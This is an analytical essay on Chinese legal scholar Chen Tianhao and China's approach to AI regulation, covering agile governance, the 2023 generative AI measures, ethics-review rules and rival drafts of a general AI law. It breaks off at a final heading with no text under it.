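# Chen Tianhao on agile governance and AI regulation in China, the European Union and the United States

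## Chen Tianhao's training, posts and writings

Chen Tianhao (陈天昊) is a Chinese legal scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His main field is administrative law, the law on what public authorities may do and how courts can check them. Since 2023 he has also published on digital regulation, including articles on finance data and self-driving cars. He helped draft the Model AI Law, a non-binding proposal by a large group of scholars for a general AI law in China.

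The debate Chen has joined is as much about the timing of regulation as its content. A legislature may need years to pass a statute, while AI systems change within months. Agile governance is one response, in which regulators issue limited rules quickly and revise them as they learn. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, are explicitly provisional. In 2024 the European Union instead adopted the AI Act, a general regulation that sets duties by level of risk. The United States has no general federal AI law.

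Most of Chen's work concerns other subjects, and his academic publications on digital subjects all have co-authors, so his part in this is easy to overstate.

### Training and posts

Chen studied law in China and then in France. Tsinghua University lists a bachelor's degree in law (2005–2009) and a master's in constitutional and administrative law (2009–2012), both from Southwest University of Political Science and Law. He also took a master's in public law at the University of Strasbourg (2011–2012) and a doctorate in public law at the University of Bordeaux (2013–2017). He held an Eiffel scholarship from the French foreign ministry.

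Chen's years in France matter because French law treats many government contracts as a separate category. Such a contract binds both sides, but the public authority can change or end it when the public interest requires, usually with compensation, and disputes go to the administrative courts. The Chinese counterpart is the administrative agreement. A typical example is a concession under which a private company runs a city's water supply. Chen wrote about the connection between the two systems in a 2016 article in the *Revue française de droit administratif*, while still a doctoral student. Its title refers to the French "genes" of Chinese administrative contract law.

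Chen is a tenured associate professor at Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management, where he also directs the Center for Law and Governance. He is deputy director of the Institute for Government Management and Innovation. He was teaching at Tsinghua by 2019, when he won a first prize in the university's competition for young teachers. He teaches a public law course for students of public administration and an undergraduate course on digital governance.

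A second listing, Tsinghua University's *CHEN Tianhao*, also places him at the Institute for AI International Governance. It repeats the biography from his school and gives him no separate title at the institute. The institute's dean is Xue Lan, who, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, also chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance. Between 2000 and 2018, Xue rose from associate dean to dean of the school where Chen now works. Their shared affiliation is not evidence that Chen holds Xue's published views on AI governance.

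Chen also holds roles outside the university. The Supreme People's Court chose him for the fourth cohort of its "Legal Research Scholars", and he sits on the councils of two China Law Society research associations, one for administrative law and one for cyber and information law. He belongs to a rule-of-law committee of the China Zhi Gong Party, one of the small parties that operate under Communist Party leadership. Tsinghua University says that national, provincial and ministerial bodies have adopted his internal reports. It does not name the reports or their subjects, so this is not evidence that Chen contributed to any particular AI rule.

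### What Chen has written

Tsinghua University sorts Chen's publications into three strands, with 24 entries in all. The proportions are lopsided.

| Strand | Entries | Years | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative and French law | 14 | 2013–2023 | Chen alone |
| Empirical study of courts and government | 5 | 2020–2024 | With co-authors |
| Digital law | 5 | 2023–2025 | With co-authors |

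The first strand is doctrinal work, concerned with what the rules are and how they fit together. It consists of twelve articles, a translation of the French Code of Administrative Justice and some textbook chapters. Nine of the articles are about public contracts, including "The Identification and Boundaries of Administrative Agreements" (2019) and a 2022 article in *China Legal Science* on how such agreements may be modified and terminated. The other three deal with French subjects: the codification of administrative law, the reform of administrative litigation, and the governance of universities.

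The second strand of Chen's work is about how courts and agencies behave in practice. In a 2024 *China Quarterly* article, Chen, Xu Wei and Yu Xiaohong assess the system under which chief officials appear in court when someone sues their agency. "Judicializing Public Interests", which the three wrote with Sheng Yu and published the same year, examines how government bodies perform when their actions may face judicial review. Chen also wrote a 2023 article with Su Yipo on China's intellectual property courts.

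The digital strand is even smaller than its five entries suggest, because two of them are versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the Model AI Law, where Chen is one of many authors. He is listed seventh for version 2.0 and third for version 3.0, but the later list is alphabetical after the first name, Zhou Hui, so his higher position doesn't show that he did more of the drafting. The other three entries are articles: one with Xu Wei on the supervision of open finance data (2023), one with Xu Wei and Zhao Jing on courts as a source of policy information in emerging industries (2024), and one with Liu Yuchen on autonomous driving (2025). Only the last has an AI technology in its title. "The Scenery and Hidden Worries of a Digital Utopia", a newspaper article in *Legal Weekly* from September 2023, is the only piece on a plainly digital theme that the university lists without a co-author.

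The university's account does not explain why Chen, a specialist in public contracts, turned to AI, but the dates of his articles offer a partial clue. The contract articles run from 2015 to 2022, the empirical ones begin in 2020, and the first digital one came out in 2023, the year of the Interim Measures. He also continued to write about public contracts, contributing to *China Bidding* and *China Government Procurement News* in October and November 2023.

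A plausible link between administrative agreements and AI regulation is the role of the public authority in both. A lawyer who studies administrative agreements has to ask when the authority may change terms on which a private company has relied, and what a court can do about it. AI rules that can be made and revised quickly raise much the same question about the company's product rather than its contract. This link is inferred from the titles, and the real reasons for Chen's interest in AI may have been more ordinary. A job in a policy school whose former deans include a leading scholar of AI governance would be enough to explain some interest in the subject.

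### Public comments and the ethics-review rules

Tsinghua University also lists five interviews and four articles as Chen's press work from 2023 to 2025. Three of the interviews were with the state news agency Xinhua. One was about a campaign against telecom and online fraud, and the other two were about the revision of China's law on minor public-order offences. In the second of these, in June 2025, he discussed how the new law responds to security risks from cyberspace and emerging technologies. The list includes no talks at international dialogues or at Tsinghua's own AI forums, so his position on AI has to come from his publications.

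The two remaining interviews are closer to AI. Both were about ethics review, in which a committee examines a research project for risks to people, animals or society. China tightened this procedure after a scandal in late 2018, when news broke that a Chinese scientist had produced the first gene-edited babies. According to Caixin's *How China Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research* (2023), the country's top party and state bodies announced a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission less than a year later, and it has since set up subcommittees for life sciences, medicine and AI. In April 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology published draft measures on ethics review.

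Chen spoke to *Caixin Weekly* for a cover story in June 2023, while the draft was still open. According to Tsinghua University, he discussed how to improve the framework for carrying out ethics review on the basis of responsible innovation, roughly the idea that researchers should weigh a technology's effects while they develop it. Article 1 of the final measures names responsible innovation among their aims, but the phrase is common in research policy, so its use there does not show that Chen influenced them.

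The final text is dated 7 September 2023. China's Ministry of Science and Technology published it on 8 October with an accompanying notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), in the name of ten bodies, including the Ministry of Education and the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission. The measures took effect on 1 December, as Li (2023) had reported in advance in *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D*. In his second interview, on 11 November, Chen interpreted the measures for *Legal Daily*, in an article headlined "Scientific and Technological Activities Should Adhere to Moral and Ethical Principles". The university records only the topic of the interview, so its record does not show whether he supported or criticised the measures.

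The measures apply well beyond medicine. *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, the English translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, shows that they cover research with human participants (including research that uses personal data), animal experiments and any other research that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. An organisation that does ethically problematic research must set up a review committee. Among the topics that need review are changes to the genes of human germ cells and brain implants that connect to a computer. Two kinds of AI are also covered: models capable of swaying public opinion, and systems that make decisions largely on their own where human life could be at risk.

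For AI, a more detailed procedure arrived on 3 April 2026, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued separate trial measures. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an English translation, the steps are as follows:

1. Before a project starts, the person in charge applies to the organisation's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the organisation has no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithm, the data sources and the expected uses, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
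2. Under the general procedure at least five committee members meet. They look at matters such as bias in the training data and whether users can intervene in the system's operation.
3. The committee approves the project, asks for changes or refuses, normally within 30 days. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal.
4. If the project is on a special list of activities, a group of experts convened by the authorities re-examines the committee's opinion.
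5. The committee reviews approved projects again, generally at least once every 12 months, or every six months for those on the list. It can suspend or stop a project if the risks have changed.

Geopolitechs compares this to the regulation of medicines. The comparison fits the repeated checks better than the first approval, which an organisation's own committee decides in most cases. Two ministries draw up the special list and can adjust it as needed, so they can change where the system's heaviest duty applies without issuing new measures. This is close to agile governance in practice, although nothing connects Chen with the 2026 text.

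### Three levels of Chinese rules

Ministries and other central bodies issued both sets of ethics measures. This places the measures fairly low in the Chinese legal order, because a rule's rank depends on who made it. National laws come from the National People's Congress, the legislature, and its Standing Committee. They rank above the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue, rank below both. They bind companies and citizens but must not conflict with anything above them. The ethics measures of 2023 cite the national Law on Progress of Science and Technology as part of their basis.

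The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the work on the Interim Measures on generative AI, which are a departmental rule. A general AI law like the one outlined in the Model AI Law would rank two levels higher, at the top.

Chinese AI policy tends to begin with lower-level rules. Lu Xu, a specialist in Chinese law at Lancaster University, told the online magazine Domino Theory in 2026 that the central government is wary of stifling innovation with early legislation, so it starts with ministerial rules and may later move up to a State Council regulation and then a national law. Meanwhile, local governments try out their own policies, and the central government can pick from the results.

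To show how readily officials can change a ministerial rule, Lu Xu gave the example of a draft from the internet regulator on AI services that imitate human companionship. Article 13 would forbid companies from offering elderly users a service that simulates their relatives. The draft came without a rationale for the ban, and it was unclear whom the regulator would count as elderly. Lu Xu did not expect a long public debate on either point, saying that if the ban proved harmful or unpopular, "it's just a rule. We can change it." Officials can easily correct such a rule, but until they do, companies and users have to live with a ban that nobody has justified to them.

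## Agile governance and the legal limits on regulators

Lu Xu's remark that officials can simply change a ministerial rule describes a habit of Chinese regulators. Agile governance turns that habit into a theory, under which a regulator can issue a rule before all the facts are in if the rule is easy to change. Xue Lan, the theory's best-known Chinese advocate, is a scholar of public policy and has said more about speed than about the companies and citizens treated badly under hasty rules, who are probably where an administrative lawyer would start.

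### From the World Economic Forum to Beijing

Hua, in *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China*, traces the term "agile governance" to a World Economic Forum white paper of January 2018, though the Forum's website dates it to April. That paper, *Agile Governance* (2018), defines the term as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" and adds that governments no longer make policy alone. Although the Forum wants agile governance because governments, companies and civil society groups are struggling to keep up with new technology, its definition doesn't mention speed. It also doesn't mention legal authority or review.

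The phrase "agile governance" spread quickly through official documents. Hua finds it in the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and in the AI safety framework that a national standards committee released in September 2024. That same month, the United Nations also called for an "agile" approach in its Global Digital Compact. The term is probably too broad to entail much specific commitment, since it suits all three documents.

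Xue's version has more content. In 2019 he published an article on agile governance and emerging industries with Zhao Jing, a Tsinghua colleague who later wrote with Chen. In a June 2026 podcast interview, *Agile Governance*, Kuo asked him what the idea is a reaction against. Xue began by explaining that officials ordinarily make a regulation by studying the problem thoroughly, trying to leave no gaps, consulting experts and affected groups on a draft, and following the required procedure. By the time they finish, he said, the technology has changed. "You can't be comprehensive," he said. "You can't be accurate on everything."

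He had given a fuller account two months earlier, at a public meeting on Capitol Hill that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired. In the transcript that his institute published, I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he describes three elements:

- Regulators act quickly, accept that a rule will have holes, and update it later.
- Government and companies stop playing cat and mouse and work on the risks together.
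- Regulators avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, except when there is a clear danger to the public interest.

Xue describes expert review, consultation and due process as causes of delay, but they are also the main protection against a badly made rule. He doesn't propose to abolish them, and at the same meeting he described the quick rules as additions to the ordinary statutes on personal information, data security and cybersecurity. He calls this gradual way of building rules "adaptive governance" and includes the Interim Measures and companies' voluntary safety commitments in it. He also said that the Chinese system still has weaknesses, but didn't name any.

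Regulators who give up on completeness still need a way to choose between a nudge and a ban. In *人工智能敏捷治理实践*, Xue Lan, Jia Kai and Zhao Jing (2024) propose sorting AI applications by risk and by the character of the industry, then matching each class to a set of policy tools. They base this proposal on the premise that agencies with a bureaucratic chain of command cope badly with uncertainty.

### Light rules, voluntary standards and sandboxes

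Kuo also asked how agile governance differs from light-touch regulation. Xue answered that it should still govern, only by quicker means. Regulation can be fast without being light. In 2017, for example, seven Chinese agencies ordered an immediate stop to all initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling new digital tokens. In *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, a law article on flexible regulation of the digital economy, Liu Quan (2022) doubts that a blanket ban was the best measure, since Germany, the United States and Singapore sorted the tokens by type. The ban's speed alone didn't make it agile in Xue's sense, which also requires revision. However, Xue's preference for nudges blurs the distinction between agile governance and light-touch regulation.

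Waiting may also count as agile, as the essay "But Forbearance Can Be Agile, Too" argues in *From Regulation 1.0 to 2.0*, The Regulatory Review's series on agile regulation. Liu Quan's subject, "inclusive and prudent regulation", is closer to this view. It also has firmer legal standing, because the phrase appears in Article 55 of China's Regulation on Optimising the Business Environment, in force since 1 January 2020. When a business's direction is still unclear, Liu Quan would have regulators hold off on writing rules, watch the business, and step in early if it crosses a safety line. Some local authorities set the observation period at one or two years. Xue would instead issue an imperfect rule and correct it later.

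Voluntary standards differ from both because they don't bind anyone who declines to follow them. A ministry's ethical guideline is similar. Wang (2025) reported in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* that China's Ministry of Science and Technology released one for driving automation on 23 July 2025, with separate norms for different types of system. Officials can write and replace such a guideline quickly, which suits an agile regulator, but a carmaker can treat it as advice.

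A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product under adjusted rules. Britain's financial regulator launched the first in 2015. China's central bank began its own trials in 2019, and five Chinese agencies introduced a sandbox for vehicle safety in February 2022. A sandbox covers only the firms taking part, whereas a quick departmental rule binds a whole industry. In the 2026 speech that Pekingnology translated, Xue lists sandboxes as one tool alongside auditing, certification and liability rules.

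The outline of China's 15th Five-Year Plan is the first to name sandboxes for emerging industries, according to Huang Boping and Qin Xuanzi (2026) in *技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究*. The outline pairs them with "trigger-based" regulation, in which officials step in once a set condition is met. Huang and Qin would use sandboxes for the unknown risks of a new technology and triggers for the familiar risks of a mature one.

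### Chen's three papers

Only one title on Chen's publication list contains the word "agile": "Regulating Agile Supervision: Regulatory Challenges and Improvement Paths for Open Finance Data", which he and Xu Wei published in *Governance Studies* (治理研究) in 2023. Open finance generally means that a bank, with a customer's consent, shares the customer's data with other firms so that they can offer services such as loans or budgeting apps. The English title refers to regulating agile supervision, which suggests that Chen and Xu see agility as a power that needs rules and don't simply favor faster regulation. Tsinghua University lists only the article's title, so the listing doesn't show their method or which limits they would place on a regulator.

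The same applies to "How to Govern Autonomous Driving?", which Chen and Liu Yuchen published in *Zhejiang Academic Journal* (浙江学刊) in 2025. Its subtitle lists how the technology achieves its functions, the ethical challenges, and systems of governance, but not agility. Other scholars disagree on whether agility suits driverless cars. In *Agile Governance*, Shen, Zhu and Zhang (2024), of a Chinese automotive research centre, recommend it because the risks are highly uncertain and the technology changes in ever shorter cycles. *Generation and Governance of Ethical Risks in Autonomous Driving* (2026) is more critical, finding that sandboxes cope badly with real roads and that adaptive governance neglects ethical concerns. The title and subtitle of Chen and Liu Yuchen's paper don't show which view they are closer to.

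The paper on courts is much better documented. Chen, Xu and Zhao (2024), in *The Court as a Policy Information Discoverer*, ask what local courts contribute to public policy. Earlier research had mostly looked at constitutional and supreme courts, which influence policy from the top down. Chen and his co-authors are interested in what comes up from below. Governments, they argue, struggle to gather the information they need about fast-changing industries, while a local court receives some of it without searching, because people bring it their disputes. They describe three mechanisms:

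- **Collecting.** A lawsuit gives people who would struggle to take part in policymaking a way to put their side.
- **Scanning.** Courts hear a great many cases, and the extreme ones help to show where the boundaries of a policy lie.
- **Extracting.** Each side has to answer the other's claims with evidence, and from that contest a judge may distil a solution that policymakers could adopt.

The evidence consists of six cases from emerging industries, covering issues such as platform liability, privacy and data ownership, and interviews conducted from July 2020 to January 2021 with three legislators, 14 judges and 11 government officials. The authors chose the cases to illustrate the mechanisms, and six such cases can make the mechanisms believable but can't show how often policymakers listen. Half of the interviewees were judges, who have some reason to think well of courts' contribution.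 The interviews also predate the Interim Measures by more than two years.

The paper's summary presents local courts as active participants in policymaking. It proposes no regulatory reform and doesn't use the term agile governance, but the paper addresses something Xue's account needs, which is a way for regulators who issue rules with gaps to learn where the gaps are. Companies will report the gaps that hurt them, but a court can also hear from their customers and competitors, and it has to test what they say.

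### A ride-hailing fine in Jinan

A transport case in Liu Quan's article, which is his example rather than Chen's, covers the whole cycle from a new risk to a court challenge.

Ride-hailing arrived in Chinese cities with almost no entry requirements, and anyone with a licence and a car could register as a driver. Subsidy and price wars followed, and traditional taxis faced competitors who worked under different conditions. In Jinan, the passenger transport office applied its existing taxi rules. It fined a driver 20,000 yuan for running a taxi service without a permit and confiscated his earnings.

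In 2016, the General Office of the State Council extended the category of taxi services to cars booked online, and seven ministries then issued interim measures requiring separate permits for the platform, the driver and the vehicle. Some cities added their own conditions on matters such as the driver's household registration or education, or the car's engine size.

The driver had meanwhile gone to court. In 2017 the Jinan Intermediate People's Court agreed that he had operated without a permit, but it cancelled the penalty. The court reasoned that when a new service meets a public need and encourages innovation, a judgment of its harm should consider public feeling as well as the existing rules. Liu Quan approves of the result on grounds of proportionality, since the harm was small and the penalty severe.

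Every stage of the agile cycle took place, but the outcome was mixed. The ministries revised the rules, but Liu Quan reports that the new conditions were so strict that violations became widespread and many cars kept operating illegally. The court helped one driver but left the permit system unchanged. Its reliance on public feeling also makes it harder for other drivers to know before starting work how a court would treat them, since they can't look up public feeling as they can a regulation.

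The order of events is a problem for the idea that courts give regulators policy information. The ministries had already written their new rules when the judgment came, so it could not have informed the rules, although the dispute itself may have. Courts are slow, and a regulator who revises rules quickly may not wait for them.

### Certainty, discretion and the courts

Liu Quan worries mainly that companies can't plan around flexible regulation. "Inclusive and prudent" is a vague standard, and tailoring treatment to each business may lead to different decisions on the same conduct. He also warns of selective enforcement and sudden campaigns. He is writing about inclusive and prudent regulation, but his objection applies at least as strongly to agile governance, where even a clear rule may not last. Kuo's interview includes a chapter on whether China's 2021 crackdown on technology companies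 was a failure of the model or "agility of a different kind", though the companies would have experienced it in much the same way in either case.

Liu Quan's reply is to make up in procedure for what the rules lack in certainty. He would open decisions to the people they affect and have regulators analyse each measure in four steps:

1. They settle the aim, in light of matters such as economic conditions, public expectations and the cost of regulation.
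2. They look for measures that have a real connection with the aim.
3. Among equally effective measures, they choose the one that burdens companies least.
4. They weigh the costs against the benefits and drop the measure if the harm is out of proportion.

He also points to published lists of violations that officials will excuse. A 2021 list from Shanxi province has 81 items. Companies can at least learn from such lists which violations won't be penalized. The four steps are harder to carry out quickly, and Liu Quan doesn't discuss how an agency in a hurry would manage them. The agency could perhaps do a rough version before issuing a rule and a full one when revising it.

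Discretion is a related problem, because officials have to decide whether, when and how strictly to intervene, and their own incentives can distort those decisions. Peer-to-peer lending websites, which matched small investors with borrowers, are an example of what officials fear. The first Chinese one opened in 2007 and regulators were tolerant, but a wave of failures in 2018 left investors with heavy losses. An official who remembers this may prefer to be too strict, because nobody is blamed when strict regulation keeps a business from growing.

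To address this, Liu Quan wants checks on new rules but also more tolerance for officials who make honest mistakes. A legality review would check whether the agency had the authority to make the rule, followed the procedure and avoided inventing permits, and a further review would assess the rule's effect on competition. More tolerance may well encourage officials to experiment, but it does nothing for a company that an honest mistake has ruined. Neither Liu Quan's article nor Xue's account to the Senate panel includes anything like the compensation for rule changes that is usual in French public contracts.

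Xue's wish to end the game of cat and mouse raises a different concern, because cooperation between a regulator and a company is often informal. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) describes some of this cooperation. Chinese companies have to tell the government how their apps work and keep officials up to date, and regulators look more closely at apps they think can sway public opinion. A partner at the law firm Fangda Partners also told the newspaper that some large technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies.

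A small company has less bargaining power, so it will find it hard to refuse a suggestion from an agency that could later fine it. A suggestion also leaves little to challenge, and the Supreme People's Court's 2018 interpretation of the Administrative Litigation Law excludes "administrative guidance" from judicial review. Zhu (2026), in *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, identifies six main groups with a stake in Chinese AI policy and concludes that whether the agile approach matures will depend on trust between them. That forecast may be right, but trust gives a company no remedy if it breaks down.

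Liu Quan recognises that the close contact in a sandbox can lead to "regulatory capture", in which the regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. As a partial safeguard, he would have an independent body evaluate the results. He also favours settlements in which a company promises to improve its compliance and the agency reduces or drops the penalty after a trial period. Such a settlement at least puts the terms in writing. Chen's older work comes closest to the debate here, in papers he wrote alone on the principle of equality in administrative agreements (2019) and on how to review the legality of such agreements (2020). Their titles don't show whether he would apply the same principles to a settlement with a regulator.

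Liu Quan's last safeguard is the courts. He wants them to examine whether enforcement was reasonable as well as lawful, and to review the documents it was based on. Article 53 of the Administrative Litigation Law lets a person who sues over a decision ask for such a review, but it excludes departmental rules such as the Interim Measures. A court may decline to apply a departmental rule that conflicts with a higher law, but it can't annul the rule. A company that objects to an AI rule will therefore usually have to wait for a decision against the company and sue over that, as the driver in Jinan did.

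In 2024 Chen, Xu Wei and Sheng Yu published "How Can a Proactive Government Accept Judicial Supervision?" The question presupposes active government and is about how judicial review can work alongside it. The limits on review also affect the argument Chen makes with Xu and Zhao about information. When people can't challenge a rule in court, judges have less information to pass on to the officials who wrote it.

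## From the 2023 generative AI rules to a general AI law

The *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) went from public draft to binding rule in about four months. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. Seven agencies issued the final text on 13 July, and it took effect a month later.

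The text changed a good deal along the way. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the April draft as strongly focused on control and the July text as a sudden turn towards innovation. Three of the changes show how the agencies softened it:

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Everything from development to the finished service | Only services offered to the public in China |
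| Training data | Providers had to ensure that the data were accurate and objective | Providers must "take effective measures to improve the quality of training data" |
| Generated content | Had to be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |

In the last two rows, the final rules replace the draft's guarantee with a duty to try. No company could honestly promise that everything in a huge training set was true, so the draft would probably have put most providers in breach from their first day. But "effective" has no fixed meaning, so the regulator has to decide whether a provider has tried hard enough.

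### What providers must do

The Measures apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public, including through an interface that other companies build into their own products. Providers must train their models on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information unless another legal ground applies. They must also label generated images and videos, protect what users type in, and take steps to keep minors from becoming dependent on the service.

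The rules on illegal content are stricter. The banned material ranges from pornography to calls to overthrow the socialist system. A provider that finds such content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service, cutting them off if necessary.

Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, cite a count of 2,579 filings under this and related rules by August 2024. Of these, 1,919 were for "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-made or AI-altered media, and 188 were for generative AI. The Measures create no permit or fines of their own. Penalties come from higher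 laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

The titles of Chen's two 2023 pieces on digital themes don't mention the Interim Measures or show what he thinks of them.

### Whom the rules protect

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies how China regulates its technology companies, argues that foreign observers pay too much attention to the restrictions in these rules. She thinks the Interim Measures and the AI laws of Chinese cities and provinces do little to protect the public and mainly signal that the state wants the industry to grow. She argues that this may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, but also risks leaving regulators behind when something goes badly wrong. In an earlier book,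 which Wang and colleagues quote, she predicted that Chinese AI regulation "will likely remain broad and vague".

The text of the Measures partly supports her. Users who think a service breaks the rules may complain or report it, but the Measures give them no separate right to compensation. Also, the test for a security assessment is about influence on public opinion, so a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to one person at a time isn't an obvious target.

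The usual reply is that the Measures were never meant to work alone. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gave a version of this reply in a *Legal Daily* interview, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). He said that the Civil Code and the Criminal Law already provide a general framework, the data laws add more specific duties, and departmental rules have dealt with new problems as they arose.

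Zhong (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, gives an example of how these laws are enforced. In September 2025, police found that a company selling AI training data had processed people's facial data without the required privacy assessment. They penalised the company and ordered it to change its practices. Zhong also quotes a lawyer, Zeng Lin, who says a judge can refer to the Measures when deciding how much care a provider should have taken. Zeng adds that the Measures can't directly settle whether training a model infringed someone's copyright, because they are only a departmental rule.

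Newer rules have also filled some gaps. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A university team told reporters that the hidden labels had cut the time to trace a false news story from an average of 72 hours to 12. That was a single case, and Zhong notes that much AI content still circulates without labels.

The reply shows that people in China have legal protection against some harms from AI. It is a weaker defence of the Interim Measures themselves, because the duty that the training-data company broke comes from the older law on personal information. Zhang's narrower point about the AI rules therefore mostly stands.

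### How the Model AI Law would work

On 15 August 2023, the day the Interim Measures took effect, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released version 1.0 of the Model AI Law. The later versions most clearly show the kind of general law Chen has helped to propose. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists 30 authors without dividing the work between them, so no particular clause can be credited to Chen.

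Version 3.0 is built around a negative list. Activities on the list need a permit, and the rest go through a simpler registration. Version 1.0, which predates Chen's listed involvement, had the same structure. Its English translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), shows how the drafters first meant it to work, though later versions may differ in the details.

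Version 1.0 has a wider scope than the Interim Measures. It covers developing and using AI in China as well as providing it, and it extends to foreign activities that affect Chinese security or interests. A company that trained a listed model purely for its own research would need a permit under Version 1.0, although the Interim Measures exempt it.

A National AI Office would lead the drafting of the list, based on a technology's economic and social importance and on the harm that could follow from an attack or misuse. It would also update the list periodically. The permit procedure has five main steps:

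1. The company applies before it starts to develop or provide the product. It must be established in China and have a Chinese citizen in charge. It also needs qualified staff, a safety assessment, an ethics review system and an emergency plan.
2. The office has 10 working days for a preliminary check of the documents.
3. It then decides within 45 days, which it can extend by 10, and gives written reasons if it refuses.
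4. The company reapplies if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risks.
5. The office can suspend the permit after a major safety incident or repeated violations, and revoke it if the problems continue.

The fourth step fits badly with how companies build AI. Even a complete application could take about ten weeks, and a developer might release several updates in that time. How often a company must reapply depends on how large a change in risk triggers the requirement, and the article sets no threshold. But the list itself is easy to revise. Parliament would fix the procedure in a statute, and the office could change which technologies fall under the law's heaviest duty as it learned more, without amending the statute. Companies could rely on the statute, but they couldn't tell from it whether next year's product will need a permit.

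Duties also apply to products that need no permit. Developers and providers must test a system's security before release and keep records that let them trace faults. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, and can demand an explanation when a system greatly affects their rights.

The draft's rules on incidents are meant to trace a fault to its source. If a bank's chatbot ran on another company's model and leaked customers' data, the bank would have to contain the leak, report it to the authorities and notify the developer. It would also have to tell its customers, unless its measures had prevented any harm to them. The developer would then investigate and, if the fault arose during development, would have to warn the model's other providers and suspend the product until the problem was solved. This is probably the most practical part of the draft, since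 a bank has no other easy way to warn the developer's other clients.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

The drafters published a revised version 1.1 in September 2023 and version 2.0 on 16 April 2024. Version 2.0 added an expert committee on AI ethics, specific duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for companies that invest in AI safety, according to Wang and colleagues. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reports that it also covered open-source AI and intellectual property in more detail. The drafting group had grown too, and MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that it included experts from 20 academies and universities and one company, some of whom advise the government on AI legislation.

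Version 3.0 came out on 29 March 2025, and the multilingual edition followed in June. Yang (2025), in *智能向善的新解法*, reports that the drafters presented Version 3.0 at a forum of the China Law Society's research association for cyber and information law, on whose council Chen sits. The new version extends ethics review to a system's whole life and adds protection for whistleblowers. It would also give small and medium-sized companies tax incentives and access to third-party evaluation.

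The proposal also adds a "policy adaptability assessment", in which officials would check whether new and existing rules still suit the technology. This is the part of the proposal closest to agile governance. It would also address one objection to making rules quickly, that a regulator may promise to revise them and then never do so.

The most disputed addition is likely to be a "safe harbour" for generative AI, which would protect a company from liability if it had met certain conditions. Zhou and colleagues present it as a way to balance innovation and accountability when it is unclear what caused a harm or who was responsible. Pan Jingui, a law professor whom Zhong interviewed, doubts that the older safe harbour for internet platforms can simply be extended to generative AI. Platforms could say they only passed on what their users wrote, but an AI developer chooses the training data,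 designs the model and filters its output, so in Pan's view it takes a real part in producing the content. The two positions are compatible if the conditions are demanding, for instance if a developer has to show that it tested for the kind of harm that occurred. A safe harbour that required only a completed filing would be hard to defend against Pan's objection.

### The rival scholars' draft

On 16 March 2024, a month before version 2.0, another group of scholars, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, released its own proposal. CSET's English translation is titled *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024). The two drafts differ most on what a company must do before launching a product.

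| | Model AI Law | Scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | A permit for activities on the negative list, registration for others | No general permit, with extra duties once a system counts as "critical AI" |
| Regulator | One national AI authority | A mechanism to coordinate several authorities |
| Liability | Exemptions for companies that actively comply, and a safe harbour in version 3.0 | Ordinary fault for most AI, presumed fault for critical AI |
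| Support for industry | Tax incentives and help for smaller companies | AI insurance and better access to data and computing power |

"Critical AI" covers systems with a large effect on infrastructure, individual rights or the interests of society. Presumed fault means that if such a system harmed someone, the developer would be liable unless it could prove that it hadn't been careless. The scholars' draft also lets developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, according to CSET.

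Wang and colleagues describe the Model AI Law as centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft as flexible and favourable to innovation. At least four of the five share names with people on the author list for version 3.0 of the Model AI Law, so they don't seem to be favouring their own side. Their contrast is fair when it comes to permits, which delay a launch, but the scholars' draft is stricter than the Model AI Law with developers of critical AI once someone has been hurt.

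The permit has advantages that this comparison leaves out. Officials can catch a dangerous product before anyone uses it. A company can check the list in advance, whereas under the scholars' draft it may learn only later that its system is critical. A refusal with written reasons also gives the company a specific decision to challenge in court. Whether these advantages justify a ten-week wait depends on the length of the list, which version 1.0 leaves to the regulator.

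### Whether China should pass one law soon

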